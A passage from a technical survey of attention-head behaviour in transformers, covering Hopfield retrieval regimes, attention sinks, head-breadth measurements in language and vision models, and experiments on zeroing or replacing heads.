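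If the first value is exactly zero and the first token has weight p₁, the head's output is

(1 − p₁) × (weighted average of the other values)

where the other weights have been rescaled to sum to one. Fu and colleagues describe the factor 1 − p₁ as an implicit gate that turns the head's output up or down. It can be written as

1 − p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₁ − L)), where L = log Σ_{j>1} exp(s_j)

Here s₁ is the first token's score, and L is β times the log-sum-exp term of the Hopfield energy with the first key left out. The gate opens when the query matches the other keys well enough for L to exceed s₁. For example, if 511 other keys all score 0, then L = 6.24, and the first token needs a score of about 9.2 to receive 95% of the weight.

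A query with 95% of its weight on the first token has k = 1, so it falls in the class IV range. In the Hopfield picture, it retrieves a single pattern, but almost every other query retrieves the same one, and the result carries no information about the content of the text. The query and the key do match geometrically, since Fu and colleagues found that queries cluster near the first token's key, while the other keys lie far from it.

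Like the BERT heads that fall back on separators, a head can attend to the first token on some queries and match content on others. Induction heads, for example, have nothing to match in text without repetition. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studied three induction heads in GPT-2 Small that put on average more than 60% of their attention on the first token. The median k of such a head may mostly describe the queries for which it has no match.

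The sink is also not always the first token, so a correction that removes only the first token would miss sinks elsewhere. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) uses entropy alongside first-token weight because entropy is near zero for a sink at any position. *Contribution Weights* reports several sinks in Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, and identifies sinks by a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the beginning-of-sequence token.

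### What happens to the class without the sink

As with BERT's separators, removing the sink and rescaling the remaining weights shows where else a head attends. Suppose a query can attend to 512 tokens and puts 95% of its weight on the first. The table shows four ways to distribute the remaining 5%.

| Where the remaining 5% goes | k with the sink | Class range | k without the sink | Class range |
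|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 511 other tokens | 1 | IV | 460 | I |
| Evenly over 100 tokens | 1 | IV | 90 | II |
| Evenly over 20 tokens | 1 | IV | 18 | III |
| On one token | 1 | IV | 1 | IV |

The original k is the same in all four cases, so it doesn't show how the head attends to the rest of the text. The k computed without the sink does, but it needs to be reported with the sink's weight, because the head's output here is only a twentieth of its full strength.

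How well 1 − p₁ measures the strength of the output depends on whether the sink's value is negligible. Fu and colleagues set the first token's value to zero and found a negligible loss in performance. *Contribution Weights* instead found that perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B rose steadily as the value was scaled down in layers 2 to 30. On average, the first token received 70.8% of the attention weight but contributed only 14.2% of the output. Its value pointed slightly away from those of the other tokens, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2, so it cancelled part of their combined contribution. The two results may be compatible, because a steady rise in perplexity can be small. Removing the first token can also substantially degrade a model that relies on it, according to *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), even if some of the heads that attend to it are expendable.

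Some newer models do not need a token as a sink. GPT-OSS adds a learned number to the denominator of the softmax, which acts as an extra key whose value vector is zero, so the weights on real tokens sum to less than one. If that sum is below 0.90, k is undefined unless one rescales the weights. Qwen3-Next keeps the ordinary softmax and multiplies each head's output by a separate learned gate. Its k is therefore defined, but a narrow head may contribute nothing if its gate is closed.

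### A census of Mistral-7B

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) gives the most detailed account of where the heads of a GPT-style model attend. Oskin examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 102,400 queries from four novels, in windows of 2,048 tokens. He defines sinks broadly, to include the beginning-of-sequence token, the first 64 positions of the window, newlines, and any key that takes more than 5% of the window's attention weight. The last criterion could also count a content word as a sink if many queries attend to it.

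Sinks received 59.8% of all attention weight. Their share was 84% in layer 2 and 35% to 39% in layers 0 and 13. Oskin defines a head as abstaining on a query if at least 90% of its weight is on sinks. The median head abstained on 3.8% of queries, and a quarter of the heads abstained on more than 22.6%.

Oskin does not report k, but these figures bound the effect that sinks can have on the classes. Sinks alone can give a head a small median k only if the head abstains on at least half of its queries, and at most a quarter of the heads can do so. A large average sink share does not imply that most heads are in class IV, because a query with 60% of its weight on sinks can still have a large k, as in the example with BERT's separators.

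The table shows where the weight outside the sinks went, with Oskin's categories combined into five groups.

| Tokens attended to | Share of non-sink weight |
|---|---|
| The query's own token and those up to 64 back | 52.5% |
| Content words at least 65 back | 18.4% |
| Function words at least 65 back | 17.3% |
| Earlier occurrences of the current token or their neighbours | 5.9% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting, quotes and brackets | 5.8% |

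Few heads specialised in one of Oskin's twelve more detailed categories. In the median head, the largest category held 23% of the non-sink weight. Oskin therefore calls 1,005 of the heads diffuse, but this does not mean they attend broadly in the Hopfield sense. For example, a head that puts all its weight on the previous word for one query and on a distant name for the next has k = 1 both times, even though its weight is spread over two categories.

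The mix of categories hardly changed with depth. Nearby tokens received 48% to 57% of the non-sink weight in every group of layers, and distant content words received 18% to 19%. Useful copying from distant text did vary with depth. On each half of the novels, Oskin selected the 16 heads whose attention best predicted the next token by copying. Thirteen heads were selected both times, all in layers 15 to 22. These heads come closest to retrieval by content, although their attention could be spread over several earlier occurrences of a word.

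Oskin also tested the role of sink weight by removing it from the sinks and spreading it evenly over the last 64 keys. This damaged the model more than setting the head's output to zero. Spreading the weight adds an average of recent values to the output, at a strength the rest of the model was not trained with, whereas zeroing the head only removes whatever useful output it had. The result supports the view that sinks let a head keep its output small, and that their weight is not a substitute for averaging over the text. It comes from only two layers, 0 and 8, so it may not hold throughout the model. It also shows why rescaling the weights without the sink is useful only as a measurement, since a model that used the rescaled weights would receive the head's remaining average at full strength.

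### First-token heads in BLOOM

In BLOOM, another family of GPT-style models, heads fall into two fairly distinct groups. In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, Schallon (2026) measured the average attention weight on the first token for each of the 384 heads in the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Type of head | Average weight on the first token | Heads |
|---|---|---|
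| Ordinary | up to 0.50 | 242 |
| First-token | 0.50 to 0.95 | 136 |
| Dead | above 0.95 | 3 |
| Low entropy | separate category | 3 |

Most heads had values either near 0 or above 0.8, so moving the boundary from 0.50 to 0.40 or 0.60 would change little. The share of heads that attended mainly to the first token was 44% in the 560-million-parameter model, 36% at 1.7 billion, 38% at 3 billion and 31% at 7.1 billion.

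The three dead heads must be in class IV. A head's average weight on the first token could not exceed 0.95 if half or more of its queries gave that token less than 0.90. More than half of the queries in a dead head therefore have k = 1, so the median k is also 1. The 136 first-token heads could be in any class. With 512 tokens, a head that always gave the first token 0.85 and spread the rest evenly would be in class II. A head with the same average would be in class IV if 85% of its queries gave the first token all their weight and the others gave it none, because its median k would be 1.

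In all four models, these heads were concentrated in the higher-numbered half of each layer. BLOOM uses ALiBi, a position scheme that lowers a key's score in proportion to its distance from the query, at a fixed rate for each head. Schallon attributes the pattern to steep penalties in the higher-numbered heads, but the formula in the paper gives those heads the weakest penalties. The cause is therefore unclear, though the head counts do not depend on it.

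### Softmax compared with sigmoid attention

Some attention may be narrow because of how softmax trains rather than because the task requires it. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, studied a simplified head with freely trainable scores and values. The loss depends only on the weighted average of the values, so a solution with even weights can have as low a loss as one with all the weight on a single key.

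Training nevertheless tends to concentrate attention on a single key. The value with the largest weight receives the largest update and becomes more useful, which raises its score relative to the others. For a classification loss, Varre and colleagues prove that the weights converge to a single key, although their bound on the other weights shrinks only with the logarithm of training time. For a regression loss, the weights become more concentrated but generally do not end up on one key. The effect disappears when a sigmoid function sets each weight separately, because raising one weight no longer lowers the others.

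Varre and colleagues then compared two 7-billion-parameter language models with matched training settings and computation, one using softmax attention and the other sigmoid attention. For each head, they measured the average share of the total attention weight that went to the highest-scoring token. This share was much higher for the softmax model's heads.

This comparison is good evidence that the attention function affects how narrow heads become in a large model. It does not show how much of the narrow attention is useless, because the measure does not distinguish attention to a first-token sink from attention to a relevant word. The proofs also cover only the simplified head, where training can change each score independently, whereas all scores in a real head depend on the same query and key matrices.

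### How many tokens hold 90% of the weight

Engineers trying to speed up attention on long texts measure something very close to k. *Twilight* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines top-p attention as attention to the smallest set of tokens whose weights sum to at least p. With p = 0.90, the size of this set is exactly k.

The threshold also limits the error from ignoring the other tokens. *Tactic* proves that if the kept weights sum to p and are rescaled to sum to one, the output changes by at most 2(1 − p) times the length of the longest value vector. For p = 0.90, the limit is a fifth of that length. k therefore has a practical meaning independent of Hopfield theory, although the bound applies to one head's output and not to the model's predictions.

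The counts vary greatly between queries as well as between heads. In *Full Attention Strikes Back*, the word "Galápagos" in a long passage led one query to spread its attention over many related words, and covering 90% of the weight took about 8,000 tokens. For a query that had to find a single fact planted in a text, two tokens held 96.6% of the weight. In a comparison on 35,483 tokens, the top 4,096 held 77.6% of the weight, and reaching 90% took 8,504 tokens, or 24% of the text, which is in the class II range.

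These examples come from heads that can recall distant information. *Full Attention Strikes Back* set this group at 15% of the heads in its Qwen3 models, and almost all of them were in the second half of the layers. Most other heads attended mainly to nearby tokens or sinks, which suggests smaller values of k. The published counts cover only a few selected heads, so they do not show how common each class is.

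Removing sinks does not always reveal broad attention. *Inference-time sparse attention with asymmetric indexing* (2025) set aside the first token and the 2,047 most recent ones in a context of 100,000 tokens. In most heads, the top 256 of the remaining keys still held most of the remaining weight. Those 256 are about 0.3% of the keys, far below the class IV limit of 3.1%, although they may hold less than 90% of the remaining weight. The move from class IV to class I in the earlier example is possible, but these results suggest that it does not usually happen in long texts.

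### Broad attention in the first layer

The first layer was the exception in that study because all its heads spread their weight more evenly. *ProxyAttn* (2025) also describes the first layer of Llama models as very dense, on texts of 8,000 tokens. In later layers, different heads gave high weights to largely the same tokens, but some concentrated their weight on the few highest-ranked tokens while others spread it over many more. So heads of different breadth do not necessarily select for different information.

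*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* counted how many tokens held 75% of the attention weight in Llama-3-8B, for the last query in each of 50 texts of 4,000 tokens. The count was highest in the first layer, and entropy dropped sharply after it. Using only the last query avoids the problem with the causal mask, but the counts include the sink. If the first token has about 70% of the weight, as it does on average in Llama-3.1-8B, a few more tokens are enough to reach 75%. Counts at this threshold can therefore make later layers' attention to the rest of the text look narrower than it is.

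The available profiles of GPT-2's attention heads are based on entropy. In *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained GPT-2 Small on computer code and found that about 90% of its heads had between a quarter and three quarters of the highest entropy of any head. Because this scale is relative to the model's broadest head, it can't be used to sort heads into Hopfield retrieval regimes. The causal mask also lowers average entropy. On a 128-token input, a head that attended evenly to all visible keys would have an average entropy of 3.88, compared with 4.85 without a mask.

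Ramsauer and colleagues suggested that layer normalisation helps heads in BERT leave global averaging, and Jha and Reagen's other models provide some support for this idea. Without layer normalisation, 58% of the heads had more than three quarters of the maximum entropy, mainly in the early layers. When Jha and Reagen also replaced GELU, the nonlinear function in the feed-forward networks, with the simpler ReLU, the figure was 23%. The choice of nonlinear function therefore also affects how broad attention becomes.

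Ordinary training may leave attention in the early layers broader than it needs to be. *Regularizing the Entropy Landscape of Self-Attention* added a penalty for excess entropy during the training of GPT-2 and similar models. Attention in the early layers became narrower, the heads with the highest entropy disappeared, and perplexity improved by up to 20%.

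## Regimes across layers in vision transformers

Vision transformers have no causal mask and usually take images of a fixed size, so N is normally the same for every query and every input. This avoids two of the difficulties that GPT-style models present. With 197 tokens, a common setting, a head is in class I if its median k is at least 99 and in class IV if it is at most 6.

### What changes with images

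Neighbouring patches of an image are often nearly alike, so a query that matches one patch of sky matches the others about as well, unless their position vectors separate them. This means k partly measures the size of a region. If a head spreads its weight evenly over an object that covers 5 by 5 patches, k = 23, in the class III range. In a closer photograph where the object covers 10 by 10 patches, k = 90, in the class II range. Both could be metastable states in the theory's sense if the object's keys are similar enough to one another and far enough from the rest.

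Cutting the same image into 8-pixel patches gives 785 tokens. The object then covers four times as many patches as with 16-pixel patches, but about the same fraction of N, so relative cut-offs suit images better than text.

As in BERT, the class token hardly affects the median, yet many models classify the image from that token's final vector alone. In the last layer of such a model, the patches' queries have no effect on the result, which is why *Rethinking Spatial Dimensions of Vision Transformers* (2021) leaves that layer out of its attention analysis. A median over all queries in the last layer mostly reflects the 196 patch queries and gives little information about the class token's query, the only one that affects the classification.

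Some vision transformers also have something like attention sinks. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, averaged the last layer's attention maps over the ImageNet validation set and saw artefacts in DeiT III, CLIP and DINOv2. Earlier work had traced such artefacts to tokens with unusually long vectors. A version of DINOv2 with registers, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch, had clearer maps. As with sinks in language models, one would need to calculate k with and without these tokens.

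### The Layer Instability Index

Xia and Jiang (2025), in *Energy Landscape-Aware Vision Transformers*, used k to decide which layers of a vision transformer to train during fine-tuning, which adapts a pretrained model to a new dataset. Freezing some layers, so that their parameters no longer change, reduces the computation needed.

For each batch t of training images, Xia and Jiang take the median k over a layer's heads, k_t. They then measure how far it strays from its recent level:

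LII = median over t of |k_t − m_t|

where m_t is the median of k_t over a window of about 20 batches. They call this the Layer Instability Index. After a warm-up of about 60 batches, the method freezes every layer whose index is below a threshold and trains the rest as usual.

In ViT-B/16, the index was moderate in the first two layers, lowest around layers 3 and 4, and high in layers 7 to 11. This pattern was the same on all three datasets, but the values stayed below 6 on ImageNet-1k and reached 40 to 50 on CIFAR-100 and Food-101. An index of 40 is large, since k can't exceed 178.

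The published profile gives the index for each layer but not k, so it does not show which regime the layers are in. The index is zero both for a layer that always averages over all 197 tokens (k = 178) and for one whose heads always put their full weight on one neighbouring patch (k = 1). The index also depends on breadth, because k can fall by only 4 from a median of 5 but can move far in both directions from a median of 90.

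Taking the median over heads can also exaggerate or hide changes in individual heads. Suppose seven of a layer's twelve heads have k = 10 and five have k = 120, so the median is 10. If one narrow head becomes broad, the median jumps to 65, although the other eleven heads have not changed. If instead nine heads stay at 60 while three vary between 10 and 150, the median stays at 60. A high index can therefore mean that a layer is split about evenly between narrow and broad heads, and a layer with a low index can still contain unstable heads.

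### Does a low index imply a small energy gap?

Xia and Jiang justify freezing stable layers with a lemma that links the index to the Hopfield energy. They write r for the attention weight outside the top k tokens, which is at most 0.10 by the definition of k. The energy gap is the amount by which the energy rises if one drops those tokens from the log-sum-exp:

ΔE = −(1/β) ln(1 − r)

According to the lemma, the average gap is at most L × LII + o(1), where L is a constant for the layer and o(1) vanishes as the input grows longer.

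ΔE measures only the weight in the tail, and it cannot exceed 0.105/β in any layer, stable or not. The paper describes it as the distance between the state that attention reaches and the global minimum of the energy, but both energies in the formula use the same query, and nothing in the formula involves a minimum.

The lemma also fails when the gap is constant but not zero. The proof first shows that the gap changes little if k changes little. This bounds how much the gap differs between inputs, but not its size at the median k. The proof includes that remaining gap in the o(1) term, arguing that k grows with input length. This conflicts with the proof's assumption that the sorted weights fall exponentially. For example, if each weight is e^(−0.1) times the one before it for every image, then k is always 24, the index is zero, and r = 0.091. With β = 1/8, the gap is 0.76. Additional tokens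 add almost no weight, so k stays at 24 and the gap does not shrink.

Another step replaces the mean deviation of k with the median deviation, which can be much smaller. If k is 10 in 60% of batches and 150 in the rest, its median deviation from 10 is zero, while the mean deviation is 56.

A second argument concerns Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's loss is to a layer's parameters. Xia and Jiang conclude that layers with a low index are insensitive and so safe to freeze. Their bound in the appendix has the form C(1 + γ LII), where γ is the rate at which the sorted weights fall. They drop the constant term as negligible, but for a layer with a low index it is the larger of the two terms. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect such layers to be less sensitive than others, and whether freezing them works has to be tested.

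### Results of freezing stable layers

The method typically froze 40% to 70% of the parameters. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of this method and of full fine-tuning for three model sizes. CUB and NABirds contain bird species, and Beans contains photographs of leaves. The results are averages over three seeds, without error bars.

| Dataset | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 80.1 → 82.2 | 77.9 → 82.2 | 78.9 → 85.8 |
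| Stanford Dogs | 78.3 → 82.5 | 85.3 → 85.9 | 87.4 → 89.2 |
| NABirds | 68.4 → 69.3 | 88.7 → 89.3 | – |
| Beans | 99.3 → 97.7 | 98.5 → 97.7 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5 → 92.8 | 96.4 → 96.9 | – |

The largest gain, 6.9 percentage points for ViT-L on CUB, is measured against a weak baseline. With full fine-tuning, ViT-L was less accurate than the much smaller ViT-S, which suggests overfitting or poorly chosen settings. Freezing layers limits overfitting, so freezing other layers might have helped as much.

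The paper's other headline figure is a 12.2% reduction in fine-tuning time. The introduction attributes it to ViT-B, but the figure comes from ViT-L on CUB, in a setting that made accuracy worse:

| Layers frozen | Time saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | +0.2 |
| 35% | 9.5% | +2.1 |
| 45% | 10.05% | +6.7 |
| 50% | 10.6% | +6.9 |
| 75% | 12.2% | −4.4 |

For ViT-B, the times with half the layers frozen imply savings of 5.0% on Food-101 (the paper prints 10.5%), 9.7% on CIFAR-100 and 14.2% on Stanford Dogs. On ImageNet-1k, where the layers have numbers from 0 to 11, every setting was faster than full fine-tuning but less accurate:

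| Frozen layers | Accuracy (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 89.71 | 43.45 |
| 3–6 | 89.17 | 39.59 |
| 2–7 | 89.10 | 38.81 |
| 0–7 and 11 | 87.92 | 35.09 |

The savings are modest partly because a frozen layer still has to pass gradients back to any trainable layer below it. Freezing layers 2 to 7 while training layers 0 and 1 only avoids computing the frozen layers' updates.

Xia and Jiang also compared their method with ALaST, which learns how to divide training effort between layers. ALaST was 7 to 12 points less accurate than full fine-tuning on three datasets. But it had 75% of the layers frozen, compared with 50% for their method, which also lost accuracy at 75%.

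These experiments show that freezing about half the layers can work well, but not that the index finds better layers than a simple rule would, because none of them froze the same number of layers at random or froze just the earliest ones. Erdogan and colleagues used such a rule in *LayerLock*. They observed that in vision transformers trained to reconstruct masked video, shallow layers converge first and deep layers last, and they sped up training by freezing layers in that order on a fixed schedule. This supports the idea that early layers need less training, but it doesn't involve k or an energy.

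### How broadly vision transformers attend

*LevAttention* (Kannan, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct independent evidence on k. They trained a vision transformer with six layers of six heads on ImageNet-1k and summed the 32 largest attention weights for each query. Uniform attention over 197 tokens would give a sum of 0.16. In many heads, the sum was large for many queries. When the sum reaches 0.90, k is at most 32, so the query is in class III or IV or at the narrow end of class II.

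For a given head, the distribution of these sums was similar across several images, which agrees with the low index that Xia and Jiang found on ImageNet. Only a small fraction of heads put all their weight on patches within three steps of the query, so narrow attention was not simply attention to neighbours. In the initial layers, many heads divided most of their weight between these nearby patches and a small set of keys that many queries shared.

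Kannan and colleagues also restricted all queries in a head to the same 32 keys. They chose the keys by leverage score, which is the largest share of any possible query's squared dot products that a key could account for. Accuracy fell from 76.5% to 13.3% in ViT-S/16 and from 78.8% to 48.6% in ViT-L/16. Different queries may need different keys, so the drop doesn't show that each query needs more than 32. When they trained the models with the restriction, accuracy recovered to 68.3% and 75.1%, which suggests that a model could largely learn to do without the other keys. Choosing the 32 positions at random worked about as well.

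A different measurement makes attention look broader. *Scratching Visual Transformer's Back with Uniform Attention* (2022) reports layer-averaged entropies of up to 4.4, out of a maximum of 5.3, in three sizes of supervised vision transformer, and calls this attention dense. An entropy of 4.4 corresponds to about 81 effective tokens and a k of roughly 73, in the class II range. But a layer average doesn't show whether all heads are this broad or some are broad and others narrow.

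The same paper tested giving a model a global average without using attention. A small addition to each layer mixed every token vector equally with the mean of all token vectors. This raised the accuracy of ViT-S from 79.9% to 80.5%, and attention became less dense in every layer. Some of the broad attention in ordinary models may therefore compute an average that a simpler operation can supply.

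The paper also argues that uniform attention is hard to learn because the softmax gradient is largest there. This is compatible with the small gradients that Ramsauer and colleagues associate with global averaging, because the two claims use different measures of the same Jacobian. The paper uses the sum of the eigenvalues, β(1 − Σp_i²), which is largest when all weights are equal. Ramsauer and colleagues use the largest eigenvalue, which is small in that case because the sum is split equally among 196 directions.

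### Layer profiles and the training objective

*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (Xie, Geng et al., 2022) measured the entropy of every head in ViT-B after three kinds of training. In a model trained on class labels, some heads in the lower layers attended very narrowly, and most heads in the higher layers attended broadly. MoCo v3, a contrastive method that trains a model to recognise altered versions of the same image, produced almost the same profile. SimMIM, which trains a model to reconstruct hidden patches, produced both narrow and broad heads in every layer.

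In the first two profiles, attention broadens with depth, whereas in BERT-base it starts broad, narrows in the middle layers and ends at medium breadth. *Rethinking Spatial Dimensions of Vision Transformers* also found that attention broadens with depth and likened this to language transformers, but BERT-base does not fit that comparison.

The training objective may explain much of the difference in the late layers. Reconstructing hidden patches is the closest counterpart to BERT's masked-word task, and attention in models trained this way does not become uniformly broad. *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2022) found that attention stayed narrow even in the higher layers of a tiny vision transformer trained with MAE, another reconstruction method. *An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2024) found that the MAE model's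 attention entropy was well below that of an untrained model, so training had made its heads narrow. A model that reconstructs patches needs different information at each position, whereas a classifier needs only one summary of the image.

The early layers are less clear. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared six training methods by how far away each head attends. In all six models, the first layers had more long-range heads, and the average distance was shortest around layers 3 to 6. It then rose in the models with supervised or contrastive training and stayed lower in the two reconstruction models. The early drop in distance looks more like BERT's shift from broad to narrow attention, but a head can attend narrowly to distant patches.

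The layers with the shortest distances include those where Xia and Jiang found the lowest index. One possible reason is that local heads select patches by position. All six models had heads that attend at a fixed offset from the query, such as to the patch above it. The k of such a head would hardly depend on the image, so its layer would look stable without settling into any attractor. Calculating the index separately for these heads would test this explanation.

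Broad attention in the last layers can also take more than one form. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* that contrastive training makes attention nearly the same for all queries and heads. If every query attends evenly to the same 60 patches of an object, k = 54 and the layer is in class II, even though all queries return the same average, as they would under global averaging. In models trained on labels or captions, Walmer and colleagues instead saw sparse patterns that had no apparent spatial meaning and recurred across heads and layers.

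In CLIP, which learns to match whole images with captions, much of the broad attention in late layers doesn't help locate objects. Zohra, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP*, replaced the softmax in the final layer of ViT-B/16 with a function that sets small weights to exactly zero. On the Pascal VOC images, the overlap between predicted and true object regions rose from 13.4% to 23.3% without retraining. Narrowing attention helped only where much of the weight fell on irrelevant patches. When they calculated the attention scores from values alone, attention was already concentrated on the right objects, and removing small weights reduced the overlap from 45.3% to 42.5%.

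### The effect of the training protocol

The way training images are prepared can change a layer's regime, even with the same architecture and labels. Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained a small vision transformer, with 8 layers of 8 heads and 64 patches, under every combination of three techniques. AutoAugment alters an image's shape and colours. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. Label smoothing makes the target labels less certain. The table gives the results on CIFAR-100, including the lowest attention distance and normalised entropy of any head.

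| Techniques | Accuracy (%) | Lowest distance | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5 | 0.316 | 0.551 |
| Label smoothing | 49.2 | 0.315 | 0.635 |
| AutoAugment | 55.2 | 0.254 | 0.763 |
| AutoAugment, label smoothing | 55.6 | 0.210 | 0.644 |
| CutMix | 55.1 | 0.021 | 0.096 |
| CutMix, label smoothing | 55.1 | 0.024 | 0.106 |
| CutMix, AutoAugment | 60.3 | 0.009 | 0.054 |
| All three | 63.4 | 0.008 | 0.047 |

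Every model trained with CutMix had at least one extremely local and narrow head, and no other model did. An entropy of 0.551 corresponds to about 10 effective patches, and 0.047 to about 1.2. In the model trained with all three techniques, the narrowest head was in the first layer and attention broadened with depth, while the model trained with none of them had no clear order. Santiago Toledo and Martínez suggest that CutMix has this effect because the model must classify images from parts of them.

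CutMix and AutoAugment raised accuracy by almost the same amount, but only CutMix produced narrow heads, so better accuracy does not require a narrower regime. Santiago Toledo and Martínez conclude that AutoAugment has no independent effect on locality, although it somewhat reduced the lowest distance and broadened the narrowest head to about 24 effective patches.

These results come from one small model and a single seed. With all three techniques, the lowest distance fell from 0.317 to 0.199 on CIFAR-10. The effect was weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, where the lowest distance fell from 0.301 to 0.244 with simple colour changes in place of AutoAugment.

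The amount of training data matters too. Santiago Toledo and Martínez cite Raghu and colleagues, who found that large vision transformers developed local heads in their lower layers when trained on about 300 million images, but not when trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million alone. Published profiles of the early layers may therefore disagree because the models differed in training data and image preparation.

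## Whether regime predicts the effect of removing or replacing a head

Knowing a head's regime would be useful in practice if it showed which heads a model can do without. Ramsauer and colleagues claim that most heads in BERT's first layers average over many tokens, so a simpler averaging operation can replace them. This doesn't mean that the model would work with those heads removed. Experiments intervene on heads in several ways, and a model can perform well after one intervention on a head but not after another.

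### Four interventions

Researchers can interfere with o_t, a head's output for the query at position t, in four ways:

- **Zeroing** sets o_t to zero in the trained model. It measures how much the rest of the model relies on the head.
- **Mean replacement** sets o_t to the head's average output over many inputs. It measures how much the model relies on the way the output varies.
- **Fixed attention** keeps the current input's values but replaces the weights with constants, which can be equal or follow the head's average pattern. It measures how much the model relies on the head's choice of tokens for each input.
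- **Retraining without the head** removes it and lets the remaining parameters adapt. It measures whether the model can learn to do the same work in another way.

Zeroing and mean replacement can give very different results. Suppose a head adds almost the same vector at every position of every text. The head conveys hardly any information, but zeroing it may still do damage because the later layers were trained with that vector present. Mean replacement would do almost no damage because it leaves the vector nearly unchanged.

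### What each regime predicts

Under global averaging, a head's output is close to the plain average of the values, so fixing its attention weights to be equal should have little effect on the model. But that average can differ between a text about football and one about law, and later layers may use the difference. The regime therefore gives no reason to expect that zeroing the head's output, or replacing it with its mean across texts, will also have little effect.

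For a narrow head, the prediction depends on where the head attends:

| Head | Zeroing | Mean replacement | Equal weights | Average pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global averaging | uncertain | uncertain | little damage | little damage |
| Narrow, always the previous token | damage | damage | damage | little damage |
| Narrow, chosen by content | damage | damage | damage | damage |
| Narrow, on a sink with a value near zero | little damage | little damage | damage possible | little damage |

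The damage entries assume that the model uses the head's output and that no other head duplicates it. The last row agrees with Oskin's test in Mistral-7B, in which spreading the sink's weight evenly over recent tokens did more harm than zeroing the head's output. Medium-sized metastable states have no row because the outcome again depends on whether the head selects the same positions each time.

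Regime is an even weaker predictor of the effect if the model is retrained. The model can easily relearn an average, since heads with ordinary random scores already attend broadly, but other heads may also learn to take over a narrow head's function.

The operating classes make the prediction for equal weights less certain, because class I includes heads that are far from uniform. Suppose all values have the same length and unrelated directions. The cosine similarity between the head's real output and the plain average is then about

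√(R/N), where R = 1/Σ_i p_i²

R is the participation ratio. The similarity is 1 if the weights are equal. It falls to 0.61 for random scores with a standard deviation of 1, even though such a head is in class I. It is only 0.06 for a query with 80% of its weight on one of 512 tokens, which is also in the class I range. The outputs are more alike if the values share a component, because the weights sum to one with or without averaging and so preserve that component. A head's class alone therefore does not guarantee that it will still work after averaging.

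### Gaussian averaging heads

Ramsauer and colleagues proposed a specific replacement for the broad heads in lower layers. A Gaussian averaging head has no queries or keys. It places the N token positions at equal distances on the interval from −1 to 1, so position j lies at

s_j = [(j − 1) − 0.5(N − 1)] / [0.5(N − 1)]

The attention weight from token i to position j is

A_ij = (1/z_i) exp[−½((s_j − μ_i)/σ_i)²]

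where z_i makes the weights for token i sum to one. Training adjusts μ_i, the centre of the token's attention, and σ_i, its width. The weights depend on the positions of the two tokens but not on the words, while the values still come from the current input.

The centres start at random points between −1 and 1, and the widths start between 0.75 and 1.25. At these values, 90% of the weight covers between about 60% and 88% of the positions, so every Gaussian head begins in class I. A head can leave class I, since with a small enough σ_i and the right μ_i it can attend only to the previous token. A Gaussian head that works well is therefore evidence that the model does not need content-based attention there, but not necessarily that the original head was averaging.

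Each Gaussian head has 2N parameters for its attention pattern. The query and key matrices of a standard head have 2·d_y·d_k, where d_y is the length of the token vectors. For BERT-base with 512 tokens, the comparison is

(2 × 768 × 64) / (2 × 512) = 98,304 / 1,024 = 96

The paper prints 95.5, a small arithmetic error. The ratio excludes the value matrix, which both kinds of head use. Replacing all 12 heads in BERT-base's first layer would save about 1.2 million of the model's 110 million parameters. A freely learned N by N attention matrix, as in the Random Synthesizer, would have 262,144 parameters per head at this length, which is more than standard attention has.

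Only the first version of the paper, from July 2020, reports how such replacements affect performance. Ramsauer and colleagues replaced attention with plain averaging by setting β to zero in one layer of a pretrained BERT at a time, and measured perplexity on about 500 sequences from WikiText-103. As mentioned earlier, this did the most damage in the last layers; it did almost none in the first. In another test, they put Gaussian heads into the first layer of a pretrained BERT-small, and performance did not drop substantially. The later version keeps the formula and parameter count for Gaussian heads but has no performance results for them.

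The tests support the prediction for the first layer, where class I heads are common. But that layer contains only four of BERT-small's 48 heads, and the tests did not compare broad and narrow heads within one layer. They also did not show that the first layer's heads are dispensable, because the replacements still output an average of the values.

### Zeroing heads in translation models and BERT

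Research on removing heads began before the Hopfield classification. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed one head at a time in a trained English-to-French translation model with 16 heads per attention layer, and in a BERT-base model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another.

In the translation model's encoder, removing a head caused a statistically significant change in BLEU, a score for translation quality, for only 8 of 96 heads. For four of those eight, the score improved. The two largest drops came from removing heads in the first layer, and the larger was 0.53 points from a baseline of 36.05. Michel and colleagues did not measure attention breadth, but their result is a reason not to assume that the first layer's heads are the easiest to delete.

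They also removed all but one head from a layer. In BERT, keeping the best head left accuracy within 1 percentage point of the original in every layer, and none of the changes was significant. The translation model was more sensitive, losing 13.56 BLEU points when one head was left in the last layer of attention from decoder to encoder.

A head that looks unimportant in such a test may have a duplicate. If two heads do the same work, the model can lose either one, but not necessarily both. To remove many heads together, Michel and colleagues ranked them by a gradient score. Multiply a head's output by a number ξ, normally 1. The score is

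I_h = E|∂L/∂ξ| = E|o · ∂L/∂o|

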